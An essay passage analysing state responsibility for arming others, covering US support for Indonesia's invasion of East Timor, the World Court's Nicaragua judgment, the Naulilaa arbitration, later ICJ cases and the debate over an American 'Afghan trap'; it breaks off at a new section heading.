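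Bazargan-Forward also discusses a man who throws his gun collection out of his car in a dangerous part of town to get rid of it. A criminal picks up one of the guns and commits a murder. The murderer wrongs the careless man too, but the careless man would be a hypocrite to complain. Ford has less standing to complain than the careless man, who never encouraged anybody. The members of Congress who had restricted the weapons to self-defence and the American taxpayers who had paid for them have a better claim, and both Kissinger and Suharto wronged them.

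A state that arms an ally usually takes a smaller risk with other people's lives than the ally that attacks, because the ally might never attack. If a supplier thinks there is a one in four chance that the ally will attack, and a one in two chance that an attack will lead to mass death, selling the weapons carries a one in eight risk of mass death. The ally takes a one in two risk by attacking. This is a fair defence of early arms sales to Indonesia, but it fails for the ammunition, spare parts and jets that Washington supplied after the invasion, because Indonesia had already attacked.

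The plea that Suharto chose freely is further weakened by how close Ford and Kissinger came to acting in concert with him. They discussed the timing of the invasion with him and offered to manage the public reaction. Gewirth's principle would still clear Ford, as it would clear Nixon of the Khmer Rouge's murders, but Hart and Honoré's version of the rule relieves the first actor only if the two are not acting in concert.

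### Someone else would have sold them

Arms exporters often argue that if they had refused a sale, the customer would have bought from someone else. The best-known example of this reasoning is in Bernard Williams's "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George, a chemist with small children and poor prospects, is offered work on chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. An older colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, should tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, rather than for what others do.

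On Williams's view, George can grant that the weapons will exist either way and still care whether he is the one who makes them. This is more persuasive about a chemist than about a government. A president acts for other people, and if staying in the arms trade could really save Timorese lives, leaving it to keep his hands clean would be self-indulgent. The defence therefore depends on whether staying could in fact save lives.

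The argument that Indonesia could have bought its arms elsewhere does little to excuse Washington. Other sellers did exist, and Britain became one in 1978. But in April 1976 an Indonesian general told an American officer that his forces were running short and needed "ammunition of all calibers", which suggests that nobody else was ready to fill the gap. An army equipped by one country also needs that country's spare parts. In February 1976 Newsom had suggested planning how to get round a possible ban by Congress, for instance through "friendly foreign sources of compatible equipment". Washington would thus have arranged some of the other sellers itself, so it can't use them to excuse its own sales.

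George would also do some good by taking the job, because he would work more slowly than his rival. American officials could say the same only if they used their position to restrain Suharto. In 1978 Vice President Walter Mondale suggested that Suharto let in relief agencies, which would have helped refugees, though Mondale presented this partly as a way to improve American public opinion. Kissinger had tried to keep the weapons shipments going. And if the existence of another willing seller excused the United States, it would equally excuse Britain and any other seller with a competitor, just as each of the two assassins could excuse himself by pointing to the other's bullet.

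### The alliance against communism

Ford could instead argue that he was right to support Indonesia. Communists had taken Saigon in April 1975, and Indonesia was the region's largest country, an oil exporter beside important sea lanes. Gunn (2023), in *Crimes against Humanity*, writes that the administration feared a "Southeast Asian Cuba" in East Timor. Later in December 1975, Kissinger asked his advisers if they couldn't construe "a Communist government in the middle of Indonesia as self-defense".

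The argument combines two fears, and the first, that East Timor would become communist, had little basis. Habib, one of Kissinger's senior advisers, called Fretilin communist-dominated, but the State Department's briefing paper described it as "vaguely left-wing". In September 1975 Fretilin gave up its call for immediate independence and accepted a gradual plan like Portugal's. The party adopted Marxism-Leninism in 1977, but by then it had been fighting an American-armed invader for well over a year, so this is poor evidence of how it would have governed in peace.

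The second fear, of losing Indonesia, is more serious. Ford had just watched one ally collapse and did not want to offend another over a place most Americans knew little about. But Suharto had few alternatives. He had come to power in the 1960s as his army destroyed the Indonesian communist party, which made Moscow an unlikely ally, and his government needed Western loans. Ford could also have refused politely by saying that Congress would cut off aid. Newsom had already given an Indonesian general that warning in August, though he weakened it by adding that the administration was more sympathetic than Congress.

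Even if objecting would have damaged the alliance, the harm would still have to be proportionate to what the alliance gained, and the commission's minimum death toll is nearly a sixth of the 1975 population. Ford could not have predicted that figure, and it's fairer to judge him by the guerrilla war that Kissinger asked about, but Carter's officials had reports of mass death. In 1977 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, urged him to ease the pressure on Indonesia over human rights, arguing that its decision to annex was irreversible. Washington could still decide whether to supply aircraft for the next offensive, even if nobody could undo the annexation.

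### September 1999

Suharto fell in 1998, and the next year his successor, B. J. Habibie, let the East Timorese vote on their future. The Jakarta Post's *US stood by as Indonesia deployed militia in Timor Leste conflict* (2019) uses declassified files to report that American officials had known for months that the Indonesian army was arming and directing militias to stop East Timor from leaving Indonesia. On 30 August 1999 more than three-quarters of the voters chose independence. Militias and soldiers then burned much of the territory and drove people out. Silva and Ball estimate 2,634 killings that year, with a margin of error of 626, more than in any other year of the conflict.

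On 9 September President Clinton suspended cooperation with the Indonesian armed forces, and he soon stopped arms sales. On 12 September Habibie agreed to admit a foreign force, and Australian-led troops landed on 20 September. Chomsky infers that American support had been decisive all along, since Clinton ordered a halt and "Indonesia instantly withdrew". He thinks this makes it "crystal clear" who bears responsibility.

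The timing suggests that American pressure mattered, but Indonesia faced other pressures in the same week. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank were threatening to withhold loans that Indonesia badly needed after the Asian financial crisis. A delegation from the UN Security Council flew to Jakarta and toured the ruins of Dili with the head of the Indonesian armed forces the day before Habibie gave way. Australia had troops ready to land. Washington had a good deal of influence over the lenders, so their pressure was not entirely separate from Clinton's, but the dates alone don't show which pressure moved Habibie. The last Indonesian soldiers did not leave until the end of October.

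Arguing from 1999 back to 1975 is also risky. Habibie led a nearly bankrupt country and had just lost a vote he had offered himself. Suharto in 1975 had oil money and an army that expected a quick victory, so a threat that worked on Habibie might have failed with him. The briefing paper of November 1975 is better evidence that American objections could restrain Suharto.

Washington would not be the only party responsible for the killing even if it could have stopped it at any time, though Chomsky's wording implies that it would be. In a report published by ETAN, Dunn concluded that Indonesian generals had decided on the violence of 1999. They are fully responsible for that decision, whatever Clinton could have done. Chomsky's point applies better to the spring and summer of 1999, when Indonesia already depended on foreign loans and American officials knew who was behind the militias. Clinton's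 September threat might have saved many lives if he had made it before the vote.

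## Nicaragua at the World Court

No court ever ruled on the weapons that Ford and Carter sent to Indonesia, but Reagan's support for a rebel army in Nicaragua came before the International Court of Justice. This United Nations court in The Hague, popularly called the World Court, hears disputes between states. Reagan's officials defended the policy by accusing Nicaragua of arming rebels first. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the court rejected that defense and held the United States responsible for what it had done to Nicaragua, but declined to treat the rebels' crimes as American acts.

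### The contras, the mines and the manual

In July 1979 the Sandinistas, a left-wing revolutionary movement, overthrew the dictator Anastasio Somoza, whose family had dominated Nicaragua for decades. The United States gave the new government aid at first, but suspended it in January 1981 because of reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. Later that year the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began to pay, train and arm the contras, rebels who included many former members of Somoza's National Guard. Nicaragua accused the contras of torture, rape, kidnapping, and killing prisoners and civilians.

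In early 1984, with Reagan's authorisation, people paid by the CIA laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports. The American government did not warn ships, and the mines injured people and damaged property. Around the same time, teams under CIA direction attacked oil installations, a naval base and patrol boats.

The CIA had also given the largest contra group a manual on psychological warfare in 1983. Its author, a low-level contract employee, warned against indiscriminate violence. But he advised the rebels to "neutralize" judges and police officials in front of an assembled crowd, to hire professional criminals for particular jobs, and to lead demonstrators into clashes so that some would die as martyrs. Edgar Chamorro, a former contra leader who gave evidence for Nicaragua, said he had replaced the pages on criminals and martyrs in about 2,000 copies.

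Nicaragua sued in April 1984. The United States disputed the Court's jurisdiction, lost that argument in November, and withdrew from the case in January 1985. As a result, no American lawyers cross-examined Nicaragua's witnesses. The judges tried to make up for this by relying most on admissions that hurt the speaker's own side, and they treated ministers' other sworn statements with great reserve. They also used a State Department booklet on Nicaragua's conduct, though nobody had formally submitted it.

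### Why the plea of self-defence failed

The United States pleaded collective self-defence, the right of a state to use force to help another state under armed attack. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaragua. Nicaragua called this a pretext for forcing its government to submit. The judges answered that a second motive, such as hostility to the Sandinistas, would not cancel the right if the other conditions were met, even if that motive was the stronger one.

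The American plea of self-defense depended on the meaning of "armed attack". Soldiers crossing a border can commit one, and so can a state that sends armed bands into another country, if their operation is on the scale of an attack by regular troops. But the International Court of Justice held that giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack. The main American accusation was that Nicaragua had armed the Salvadoran guerrillas, so the plea failed whether or not this was true.

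The judges found that arms had reached El Salvador from Nicaraguan territory until early 1981. They saw little evidence of a significant flow after that, and not enough proof that the Nicaraguan government was responsible in either period. They did find that Nicaraguan troops had crossed into Honduras and Costa Rica, but knew too little about these raids to say whether they amounted to an armed attack.

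The plea had other faults. A state that wants help must say that it has been attacked and ask for assistance, and the judges saw no sign that El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica had done so in time. El Salvador told the Court that it was the victim of an armed attack in August 1984, nearly three years into the contra war. The judges also thought the American measures were unnecessary, because the Salvadoran government had beaten back the guerrillas' main offensive months before the United States began them. Some of the measures, such as the mining, were out of proportion to the aid the guerrillas had received.

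American officials could still have argued that Nicaragua had intervened illegally in El Salvador without attacking it, but the judges held that such an intervention would not have entitled a third state to respond with force. They applied the same standard to Washington. They found that arming and training the contras was an unlawful use of force and an unlawful intervention, but did not call it an armed attack. On this reasoning, a state that wrongs a neighbour by arming rebels cannot make its conduct lawful by showing that another state did the same.

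Sir Robert Jennings, the British judge, worried about the gap this leaves. He agreed that supplying arms is not an armed attack by itself, but thought it might become one when combined with other kinds of involvement. The rule has a real drawback, because a neighbour could slowly weaken a government by sustaining a rebellion, and the government's allies would have no right to strike that neighbour. But the alternative would have given many Cold War governments a right to widen their wars. The Soviet Union, for example, could have claimed a right to bomb Pakistan, which trained and sheltered Afghan rebels.

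### The votes

Fifteen judges voted on sixteen points. Jennings and Shigeru Oda of Japan dissented on the main ones, chiefly because they thought the Court lacked jurisdiction to decide them. Only the American judge, Schwebel, thought that his country had essentially acted lawfully towards Nicaragua, and he argued this at great length in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (1986).

| Finding | Vote | Against |
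|---|---|---|
| Collective self-defence did not justify the American actions | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
| Arming, training and financing the contras was unlawful intervention | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
| Mining the ports was an unlawful use of force | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
| Mining the ports broke a 1956 treaty between the two countries | 14–1 | Schwebel |
| The United States should have disclosed the mines | 14–1 | Oda |
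| The manual encouraged breaches of humanitarian law, but the contras' acts were not American acts | 14–1 | Oda |

The judges also ordered the United States to stop and to pay compensation.

### Whose crimes the contras' atrocities were

Nicaragua argued that the contras were mercenaries with no real independence, so that every murder they committed was an American act. The judges first considered whether the contras depended on the United States so completely that they were in effect an arm of its government. The United States had chosen their leaders and supplied most of what they needed, but they went on fighting after Congress ended military aid in October 1984.

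The other possibility was that the United States had directed the crimes. To establish this, Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed them. Paying for the force, training it, choosing its targets and planning whole operations were not enough, because a contra unit could murder prisoners on an American-planned raid without anyone in Washington wanting it to.

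The contras therefore remained responsible for their own acts, and the United States for its conduct towards Nicaragua, including its support for them. Gewirth's principle would also hold the contras responsible for the murders, but the judges went on to ask whether the American support was itself unlawful.

The judges considered foreseeability most clearly in the case of the manual. They thought that whether encouraging crimes was unlawful depended partly on whether those crimes were "likely or foreseeable". CIA officials had told a congressional committee that the manual was meant to moderate the rebels' behaviour. This was meant to defend the agency, but it confirmed that officials had already heard reports of atrocities. Chamorro said some commanders believed that murder and mutilation were the best way to win the population's loyalty. Giving such men advice on killing judges was reckless,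 even if some CIA supervisors never read the manual, as the committee found.

An obvious weakness of the effective-control test is that a government can hire a violent force, take care not to direct its crimes, and so avoid being treated as their author. Defenders reply that a looser test would make a state the author of crimes it neither ordered nor wanted. The dispute matters less if the state must compensate the victims of harm its support made possible. The judges ordered compensation for all injury "caused" by the American breaches, but left the amount for later. They never had to decide whether a farmer the contras killed was a victim of the American decision to arm them.

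### Schwebel and clean hands

Schwebel thought that his colleagues had ignored overwhelming evidence. In his view Nicaragua had sent rifles to the Salvadoran guerrillas, helped to train them and plan their operations, and given their leaders bases and communications on its territory. He thought that together these acts amounted to an armed attack, and that the American response was "strikingly proportionate" because the United States supported rebels in Nicaragua just as Nicaragua supported rebels in El Salvador.

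Schwebel also argued from the order of events. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, the first state to use force in breach of the UN Charter is presumed to be the aggressor. Nicaragua's involvement in El Salvador went back to 1979, while its own evidence showed no American force against it before December 1981. Nicaragua's ministers had sworn that their government had "never" armed the guerrillas. Schwebel thought they denied the facts because they knew the truth would lose them the case.

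The evidence now favours him on the facts. Nicaragua's own witness, the former CIA analyst David MacMichael, told the Court he was inclined to believe the Sandinista government had been involved in arms shipments before March 1981. Former Sandinista leaders have since acknowledged helping the guerrillas, and in 1993 an explosion in Managua exposed one of the guerrillas' arms stores. The majority's finding about who was responsible for the early shipments now looks mistaken, but its ruling that such shipments are not an armed attack does not depend on that finding.

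Schwebel also argued that Nicaragua's claim should fail even if the American response was unlawful, because a claimant must come to court with clean hands. Nicaragua's, he wrote, were "odiously unclean", because it had intervened in El Salvador and then lied about it. He relied on a 1937 case about the river Meuse, in which the Netherlands complained that Belgium was drawing water through a lock, though the Netherlands was doing much the same. One of the judges, Manley Hudson, thought a court should not order one party to keep an obligation that the other is breaking. Schwebel also quoted the British lawyer Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who thought a state might lose its right to complain of illegal acts that its own illegal acts had provoked.

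The clean-hands argument is a legal form of the plea that a critic lacks standing, and Schwebel combined it with something like an offset. He called Nicaragua "indirectly responsible – but ultimately responsible" for deaths in El Salvador that apparently far outnumbered Nicaragua's own. If arming rebels makes a state ultimately responsible for the deaths they cause, the United States was ultimately responsible for the contras' victims too. Schwebel could answer that the American support was lawful self-defence, but his case would then depend on self-defence, and the clean-hands argument was supposed to succeed without it.

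The majority did not discuss clean hands, so the best replies to that argument come from elsewhere. The Meuse case concerned two states that owed each other the same duty under one treaty. Nicaragua had wronged El Salvador, not the United States, and a sailor injured by an American mine had wronged neither country. Schwebel's complaint about false testimony is stronger, because lying to judges damages the trial itself. A court can deal with that by disbelieving the witness, as the judges partly did here, without ruling that the American mines were lawful.

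The rule would also have hurt the United States. In 1980 it won a case against Iran, whose revolutionaries had taken American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran did not appear in court, but it complained of 25 years of American interference in its affairs. Schwebel cited the dissents of the Soviet and Syrian judges in that case as support for a similar principle. If their view had prevailed, Iran could have used American support for the 1953 coup as a defense against a claim about hostages taken in 1979.

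The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts rules for the UN, later declined to adopt clean hands as a general defence. In 2023, in a case about Iranian assets that American courts had seized, the United States argued that Iran's sponsorship of terrorism gave it unclean hands. The Court rejected the argument, noting that it had never recognised the doctrine as part of international law.

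### An unpaid judgment

Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives voted to give the contras $100 million. The Reagan administration had already announced that the United States would stop accepting the Court's general jurisdiction. In October 1986 Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to call for compliance with the judgment. Eleven members voted in favour and Britain, France and Thailand abstained, but the United States vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly then passed a non-binding resolution calling for compliance, by 94 votes to 3.

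Nicaragua had asked for $370.2 million as a first payment. The International Court of Justice recorded that this was a minimum figure for direct damage and excluded the killing of Nicaraguans, for which Nicaragua reserved the right to claim later. The judges refused to order the payment in advance because they did not want to obstruct a settlement. In 1990 Nicaraguans voted the Sandinistas out. The new president, Violeta Chamorro, needed American aid, and American officials had urged her government to drop the case. In September 1991 her government told the Court that it would not pursue the claim. The United States never paid. The veto and the withdrawal did not change the Court's findings of responsibility.

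### The uprising after Naulilaa

Arbitrators had considered in 1928 whether a state must pay for harm done by people it did not control. In 1914, while Portugal was still neutral in the First World War, Portuguese soldiers at Naulilaa in Angola killed three members of a German party from the neighbouring colony of South West Africa. Quimbee's *The Naulilaa Case (Port. v. F.R.G.)*, a summary for law students, attributes the killings to a series of misunderstandings, including poor interpreting. Without first demanding redress, German forces destroyed several Portuguese posts and in December captured the fort at Naulilaa. After the Portuguese retreated, the people of the abandoned region rose up and looted it, and Portugal had to send an expedition to reconquer it.

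Portugal claimed compensation for the German attacks, for the damage in the uprising, and for the cost of its expeditions. Germany pleaded that its attacks were lawful reprisals, and that even if they were not, it did not have to pay for the uprising. The published award, *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (de Meuron, Guex and Fazy, 1929), allowed reprisals only if the other state had broken the law, it had failed to respond to a demand, and the reprisals were proportionate. The arbitrators found that Germany had met none of these conditions, because the killings were a misunderstanding, the governor had made no demand, and destroying six posts was far out of proportion to the deaths of three men.

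The arbitrators rejected the idea that a wrongdoer pays only for direct damage. They thought it would be unfair to leave the victim with losses that the wrongdoer had foreseen, and perhaps wanted, merely because other events intervened. They excluded losses that arose only from exceptional circumstances the wrongdoer could not have foreseen. They held that Germany should have foreseen that driving out the Portuguese army would lead to the uprising. But they did not hold it liable for all the damage, since other causes had contributed. For example, the Cuanhama people had not yet accepted Portuguese rule when the Germans came.

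The rebels' free choice thus did not excuse Germany, as it would have under Gewirth's principle. The colonial-era arbitrators may have treated Africans as a natural force that Germany had let loose, and so never asked whether the rebels' choice mattered. The rebels may also have had good reasons to resist Portugal. Even so, the arbitrators were right to judge Germany by what its commanders could have expected to happen when the garrison left.

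The arbitrators were strict about causation. In August 1914 a German official in East Africa who wrongly believed that Germany was at war with Portugal had attacked the post of Maziua in Mozambique, killing a Portuguese sergeant and an African woman. Germany accepted responsibility despite the mistake. Portugal also wanted Germany to pay for a military expedition to Mozambique, but it had ordered the expedition six days before the attack. A local company blamed the attack for its falling revenues, but the arbitrators found no evidence of that.

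If judges had applied the Naulilaa award to Nicaragua's case, the United States would probably have had to pay for some of the contras' killings. Germany had only left a region without a garrison, while the CIA had trained and armed the killers and had heard how some of them treated civilians. Nicaragua would still have needed evidence that American weapons and money had made a difference to particular attacks, which would have been harder to prove for attacks after military aid stopped.

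### The Articles of 2001

In 2001 the International Law Commission completed its Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. Courts treat many of them as a statement of existing law, although they are not a treaty. Article 8 covers groups that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and the Commission drew on the Nicaragua judgment to explain it.

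Under Article 16, a state that helps another state commit a wrong is responsible for its help if it knows the circumstances of the wrong and the act would also be unlawful for the helper. The Commission added in its commentary that the helper must intend to facilitate the wrong, but that its help need not be essential. Ford's support for the invasion of East Timor fits this rule fairly well, because he knew what Suharto planned and the United States was also bound not to conquer other people's territory. The rule does not cover help to the contras, who were not a state. Moral complicity is broader, since on Lepora and Goodin's account the helper need not intend to facilitate the wrong.

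Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrong, the victim may hold each of them responsible but may not recover more in total than it lost. The Commission explained that one state's responsibility is not reduced because another is responsible too. This rule combines Kaiserman's view of responsibility with the usual limit on compensation. Article 39 allows a reduction when the claimant's own deliberate or negligent conduct contributed to its injury. A defendant cannot claim this reduction merely because the claimant did wrong elsewhere.

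The Commission had in mind a 1946 case in which two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and 44 sailors died. Albania had probably not laid the mines, but the Court found that it must have known about them and had warned nobody. It ordered Albania to compensate Britain in full, although whoever laid the mines was at least as much to blame.

The Articles also limit countermeasures, the modern name for peaceful reprisals. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty, that a state uses to make a wrongdoer stop or make reparation. The state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply and offer to negotiate, and its response must be proportionate to the injury. It may not use force, violate fundamental human rights, or take reprisals that humanitarian law forbids. An enemy's wrong can therefore make some otherwise illegal acts lawful,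 but never the killing of the enemy's civilians.

### The law since 2007

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Serbia had paid and supplied these forces. In its suit against Serbia, Bosnia urged the Court to replace effective control with "overall control", a looser test that the UN war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia had used in 1999. The Court refused in 2007, reasoning that the looser test would stretch the link between a state and its responsibility too far. It found that the Srebrenica massacre was genocide but was not Serbia's act. By eleven votes to four it also cleared Serbia of complicity, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbian leaders knew about the planned genocide when they supplied the help.

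However, the Court held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. The duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, and a state with more influence over the killers must do more. Serbia could not excuse itself by claiming that its efforts would have failed, since the efforts of several states together might have succeeded. But the judges ordered no compensation, because Bosnia could not show with enough certainty that Serbian action would have prevented the massacre.

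The Court has been stricter with occupying armies. Uganda occupied the Ituri district of Congo around the turn of the century, and in 2005 the judges held it responsible for failing to restrain rebel groups there. When they set the compensation in 2022, they required Uganda to prove that a particular injury in Ituri did not result from that failure. This resembles Bazargan's view that an occupier should count the victims of other people's violence in full.

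In July 2025 the Court gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change, which almost every country helps to cause. States had argued that such shared harm could not be traced to any one of them. The Court answered that scientists can estimate each state's contribution, and that an injured state may hold one polluter responsible without suing the rest. The injured state must still show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the polluter's wrongful conduct and its own losses. The opinion is not binding, but it makes it harder for a state to defend itself by arguing that others did the same.

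Nicaragua is now suing Germany over the arming of Israel. Naharnet's *Nicaragua tells top UN court Germany is violating international law* (2026) reports its argument that German weapons and other support have helped Israel commit genocide in Gaza, which Germany and Israel both deny. In April 2024 the Court refused by fifteen votes to one to order an immediate halt to German exports, noting that Germany had been approving far fewer of them, but it kept the case on its list. Germany asked the judges in September 2026 to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026). Hearings on that request ended on 10 September, according to McIntyre's *Schrödinger's Breach* (2026). By early December the Court had apparently not ruled.

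*The Monetary Gold Principle and Preliminary Objections* (Longobardo, 2026) discusses one of the issues, a rule that the Court will not decide a case if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that is not a party. In 1995 this rule defeated Portugal's claim that Australia had wrongly made a treaty with Indonesia over East Timor's seabed, because the judges would have had to rule on Indonesia's invasion first. In 1992 it did not block Nauru's claim against Australia over phosphate mining on land that Australia had administered with Britain and New Zealand, because the judges could assess Australia's conduct directly. A complicity claim looks more like Portugal's, because a state cannot be complicit in a genocide that has not happened. Nicaragua has a better chance with the duty to prevent genocide, which begins when there is a serious risk of one, although a state breaches that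 duty only if a genocide then takes place.

UN experts concluded in 2023 that the Nicaraguan government had probably committed crimes against humanity against its own people. Critics can fairly doubt its moral standing to condemn anyone, but under the Court's approach to clean hands, that doubt gives Germany no defence.

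## Afghanistan and the charge of provoking an invasion

The World Court held the United States responsible for its own acts against Nicaragua. In Afghanistan, where the CIA began helping rebels about two years before it paid the contras, critics' main charge is that American aid provoked the Soviet Union into invading at the end of December 1979. Soviet troops stayed until February 1989.

The demographer Noor Ahmad Khalidi estimated that the war killed nearly 900,000 Afghans between 1978 and 1987. Marek Sliwinski, who surveyed refugees in Pakistan, estimated about 1.25 million, or 9 per cent of the population. Refugees may have come mostly from the worst-hit districts, which would make his figure too high, but his survey also missed families with no survivors, which would make it too low. Both estimates include people who died before the invasion, because Afghans were already fighting each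 other in 1978. About five million more fled to Pakistan and Iran, according to the journalist Jay.

### The 1998 interview

Afghan communists under Nur Muhammad Taraki seized power in April 1978. They imposed radical reforms by force, treated Islam as a relic, and soon faced a rebellion in the countryside. Brzezinski, Carter's former national security adviser, told the French magazine Le Nouvel Observateur in 1998 that Carter had signed the first order for secret aid to the rebels on 3 July 1979, nearly six months before the Soviet invasion. He claimed to have written to Carter that same day that the aid would bring about a Soviet military intervention.

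The interviewer asked Brzezinski whether he had wanted the Soviets to invade. He answered that Washington had not pushed them, but had "knowingly increased the probability that they would". He then called the operation an excellent idea that had drawn the Russians into "the Afghan trap". These answers do not quite agree, because a person can knowingly raise the risk of an invasion while hoping it does not happen, but calling the operation a trap suggests that he wanted the Soviets to invade.

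When Jay later put the quotation to him, Brzezinski said it was inaccurate, and he afterwards complained that the magazine had printed excerpts without his approval. Haslam (2022), a historian of the Soviet Union, reports in *There Really Was An "Afghan Trap"* that the French interviewer insists he quoted Brzezinski word for word. Haslam also says that Brzezinski stood by the interview in 2009, when a retired CIA officer objected to it. No historian seems to have found the note of 3 July.

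### What Washington sent, and why

White House officials certainly knew of the idea of drawing the Soviets in. Early in 1979 one of Brzezinski's staff argued in *Memorandum From Thomas Thornton of the National Security Council Staff* that Kabul would never be independent of Moscow anyway, so there "might be some advantage in getting the Soviets deeply involved". He also asked, "Would we be stimulating a lot of killing to no good end?" Most of the officials he had consulted expected to gain little and preferred to keep out. Robert Gates, later CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that a Pentagon official asked in March whether it was worth "sucking the Soviets into a Vietnamese quagmire".

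Opinion shifted that month after a revolt in the western city of Herat. *How Carter's covert aid to Afghan rebels redefined his foreign policy record* (Farivar, 2025) reports that officials considered sending weapons but decided that this might "provoke vigorous Soviet countermeasures". On 26 June, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, the CIA said money for food, clothing and medicine was critical if the rebels were to last the winter. A week later Carter approved cash and non-military supplies.

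Spiers, the State Department's intelligence chief, put the total at $695,000 in *Briefing Memorandum From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*. By August the CIA had circulated two leaflets in Afghanistan, given cash to a contact among the rebels of Nuristan, and begun assembling up to fifty medical kits, each for fifty men, according to its *Report Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*. Brzezinski told Jay that the rebels presumably spent cash on rifles. But Haslam is wrong that the Americans were supplying arms from July, because Spiers dates the first authorisation of lethal weapons to 28 December, after the invasion.

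Historian Conor Tobin examined the declassified files for "The Myth of the 'Afghan Trap'" (2020). He concluded, partly from officials' caution about weapons, that the Carter administration had not tried to lure the Soviets into Afghanistan and that its policies were marginal to their decision to invade. Other documents support his conclusion. On 4 October, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brzezinski (1979) passed on Carter's wish for more public comment on the growing Soviet role and for prompt warnings to allies. Drawing attention to the Soviet role in this way would be unusual for an administration setting a trap. Carter told The Nation for *'Blowback,' the Prequel* that it was "not my intention" to inspire an invasion.

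Brzezinski's mood in December is also hard to reconcile with the interview, in which he claimed to have told Carter that they could now give the Soviet Union its Vietnam. Two days after the troops began to cross the border, Brzezinski (1979), in *Reflections on Soviet Intervention in Afghanistan*, did tell Carter that the war could become a Soviet Vietnam. But he warned against being "too sanguine" about this, because the guerrillas were badly organised and led, and he expected the invasion to hurt the United States at first.

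### What Moscow was afraid of

For most of 1979, the Soviet leaders had refused to send troops. In March the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, told Taraki that Soviet soldiers would end up fighting part of the Afghan people, who would never forgive it. He cited the American war in Vietnam. The Afghans kept asking for troops every month from April to December.

The National Security Archive (2019) uses Politburo papers to show what changed. Taraki's deputy, Hafizullah Amin, seized power in September and had Taraki murdered in October, which appalled the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. On 27 October Amin met an American diplomat, Archer Blood, for forty minutes and asked for better relations. Kabul's news bulletins led with the visit, yet Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, complained that Amin was keeping his American contacts secret. In December Andropov and the defence minister warned Brezhnev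 that the United States might put missiles in Afghanistan. The inner circle approved the invasion on 12 December.

So Moscow chiefly feared that its own client would change sides. Soviet officials did discuss CIA activity as a danger, but the money for the rebels seems to have mattered little. The aid could have contributed indirectly by sustaining a rebellion that was wearing Kabul down, but this effect was probably small too, since the winter it was meant to see the rebels through had hardly begun.

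Haslam thinks the trap was a different one. He argues that American codebreakers could by then read high-level Soviet messages, so Brzezinski knew how far Moscow distrusted Amin and only had to plant evidence that Amin was defecting. His witnesses include retired Soviet officers, one of whom, Vyacheslav Dashichev, wrote that Moscow had received false reports of planned American landings. He also relies on William Odom, Brzezinski's military aide, who told him and another historian after dinner in 2002 that Brzezinski had greeted the invasion with a clenched fist and the words "They have taken the bait".

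Odom's story deserves more weight than sceptics give it, since he was loyal to Brzezinski and asked his listeners not to repeat it. Haslam is right that governments do not always write such operations down. But Dashichev was relying on information he got later, and Haslam produces no planted message. If one turned up, the charge against Brzezinski would be much more serious than anything he said in 1998 would support, because it would mean he had deceived another government into starting a war.

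The present evidence supports only a weaker version of the 1998 claim. Some American officials saw an advantage in a deeper Soviet entanglement, and Carter approved aid after his advisers had discussed how Moscow might react. The aid probably did little to bring on the invasion. If Brzezinski privately hoped for an invasion, that would count against his character, but it would not make him responsible for it, just as a man who wishes for a murder is not responsible if someone else commits it for other reasons.

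### The Soviet plea

Moscow said that Afghan leaders had asked for its troops. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan*, a source hostile to Moscow, reports that the Soviets claimed to be answering a request from Babrak Karmal's new government under a friendship treaty of December 1978. Carter rejected this explanation in a letter to Brezhnev, which Alpha History reproduces.

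Moscow had received many real invitations, but they came from Taraki and Amin. Soviet commandos killed Amin on 27 December, and Moscow replaced him with Karmal, a rival communist. An invitation permits only what the host has agreed to, so Amin's requests for troops did not permit Moscow to kill him. Karmal could not have invited the troops as head of the government, because he became its head only through the invasion. Moscow would have had a much stronger case if it had sent troops to Herat in March, when Taraki begged for them, because the judges in the Nicaragua case accepted that a state may help a foreign government at that government's request.

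Few governments believed the Soviet justification. In January 1980 the UN General Assembly deplored the intervention by 104 votes to 18, with 18 abstentions. That month, Soviet officials banished the physicist Andrei Sakharov from Moscow after he protested against it.

The Soviet government also claimed that foreign interference had forced it to invade. Brzezinski's French interviewer remarked that nobody had believed this at the time, but that there was some truth in it. Pakistan was sheltering Afghan rebels, and the CIA was helping them. However, the interference is only a minor theme in the Politburo papers, and a government cannot easily justify a war by a danger that was not its reason for fighting. The interference also does not explain why Soviet commandos killed Amin, who was fighting the same rebels.

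In *Reassessing Soviet Motives for Invading Afghanistan*, Gibbs argues from Soviet documents that Moscow's aims were defensive and that it wanted to restrain extremists in the Afghan party who were destabilising the Soviet Union's southern frontier. This corrects Brzezinski's claim to Carter that the Russians were pursuing an age-old dream of reaching the Indian Ocean. It gives the Soviet case only limited support, because a government can sincerely fear losing a client state without having any right to keep it.

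### Ferzan on provocateurs

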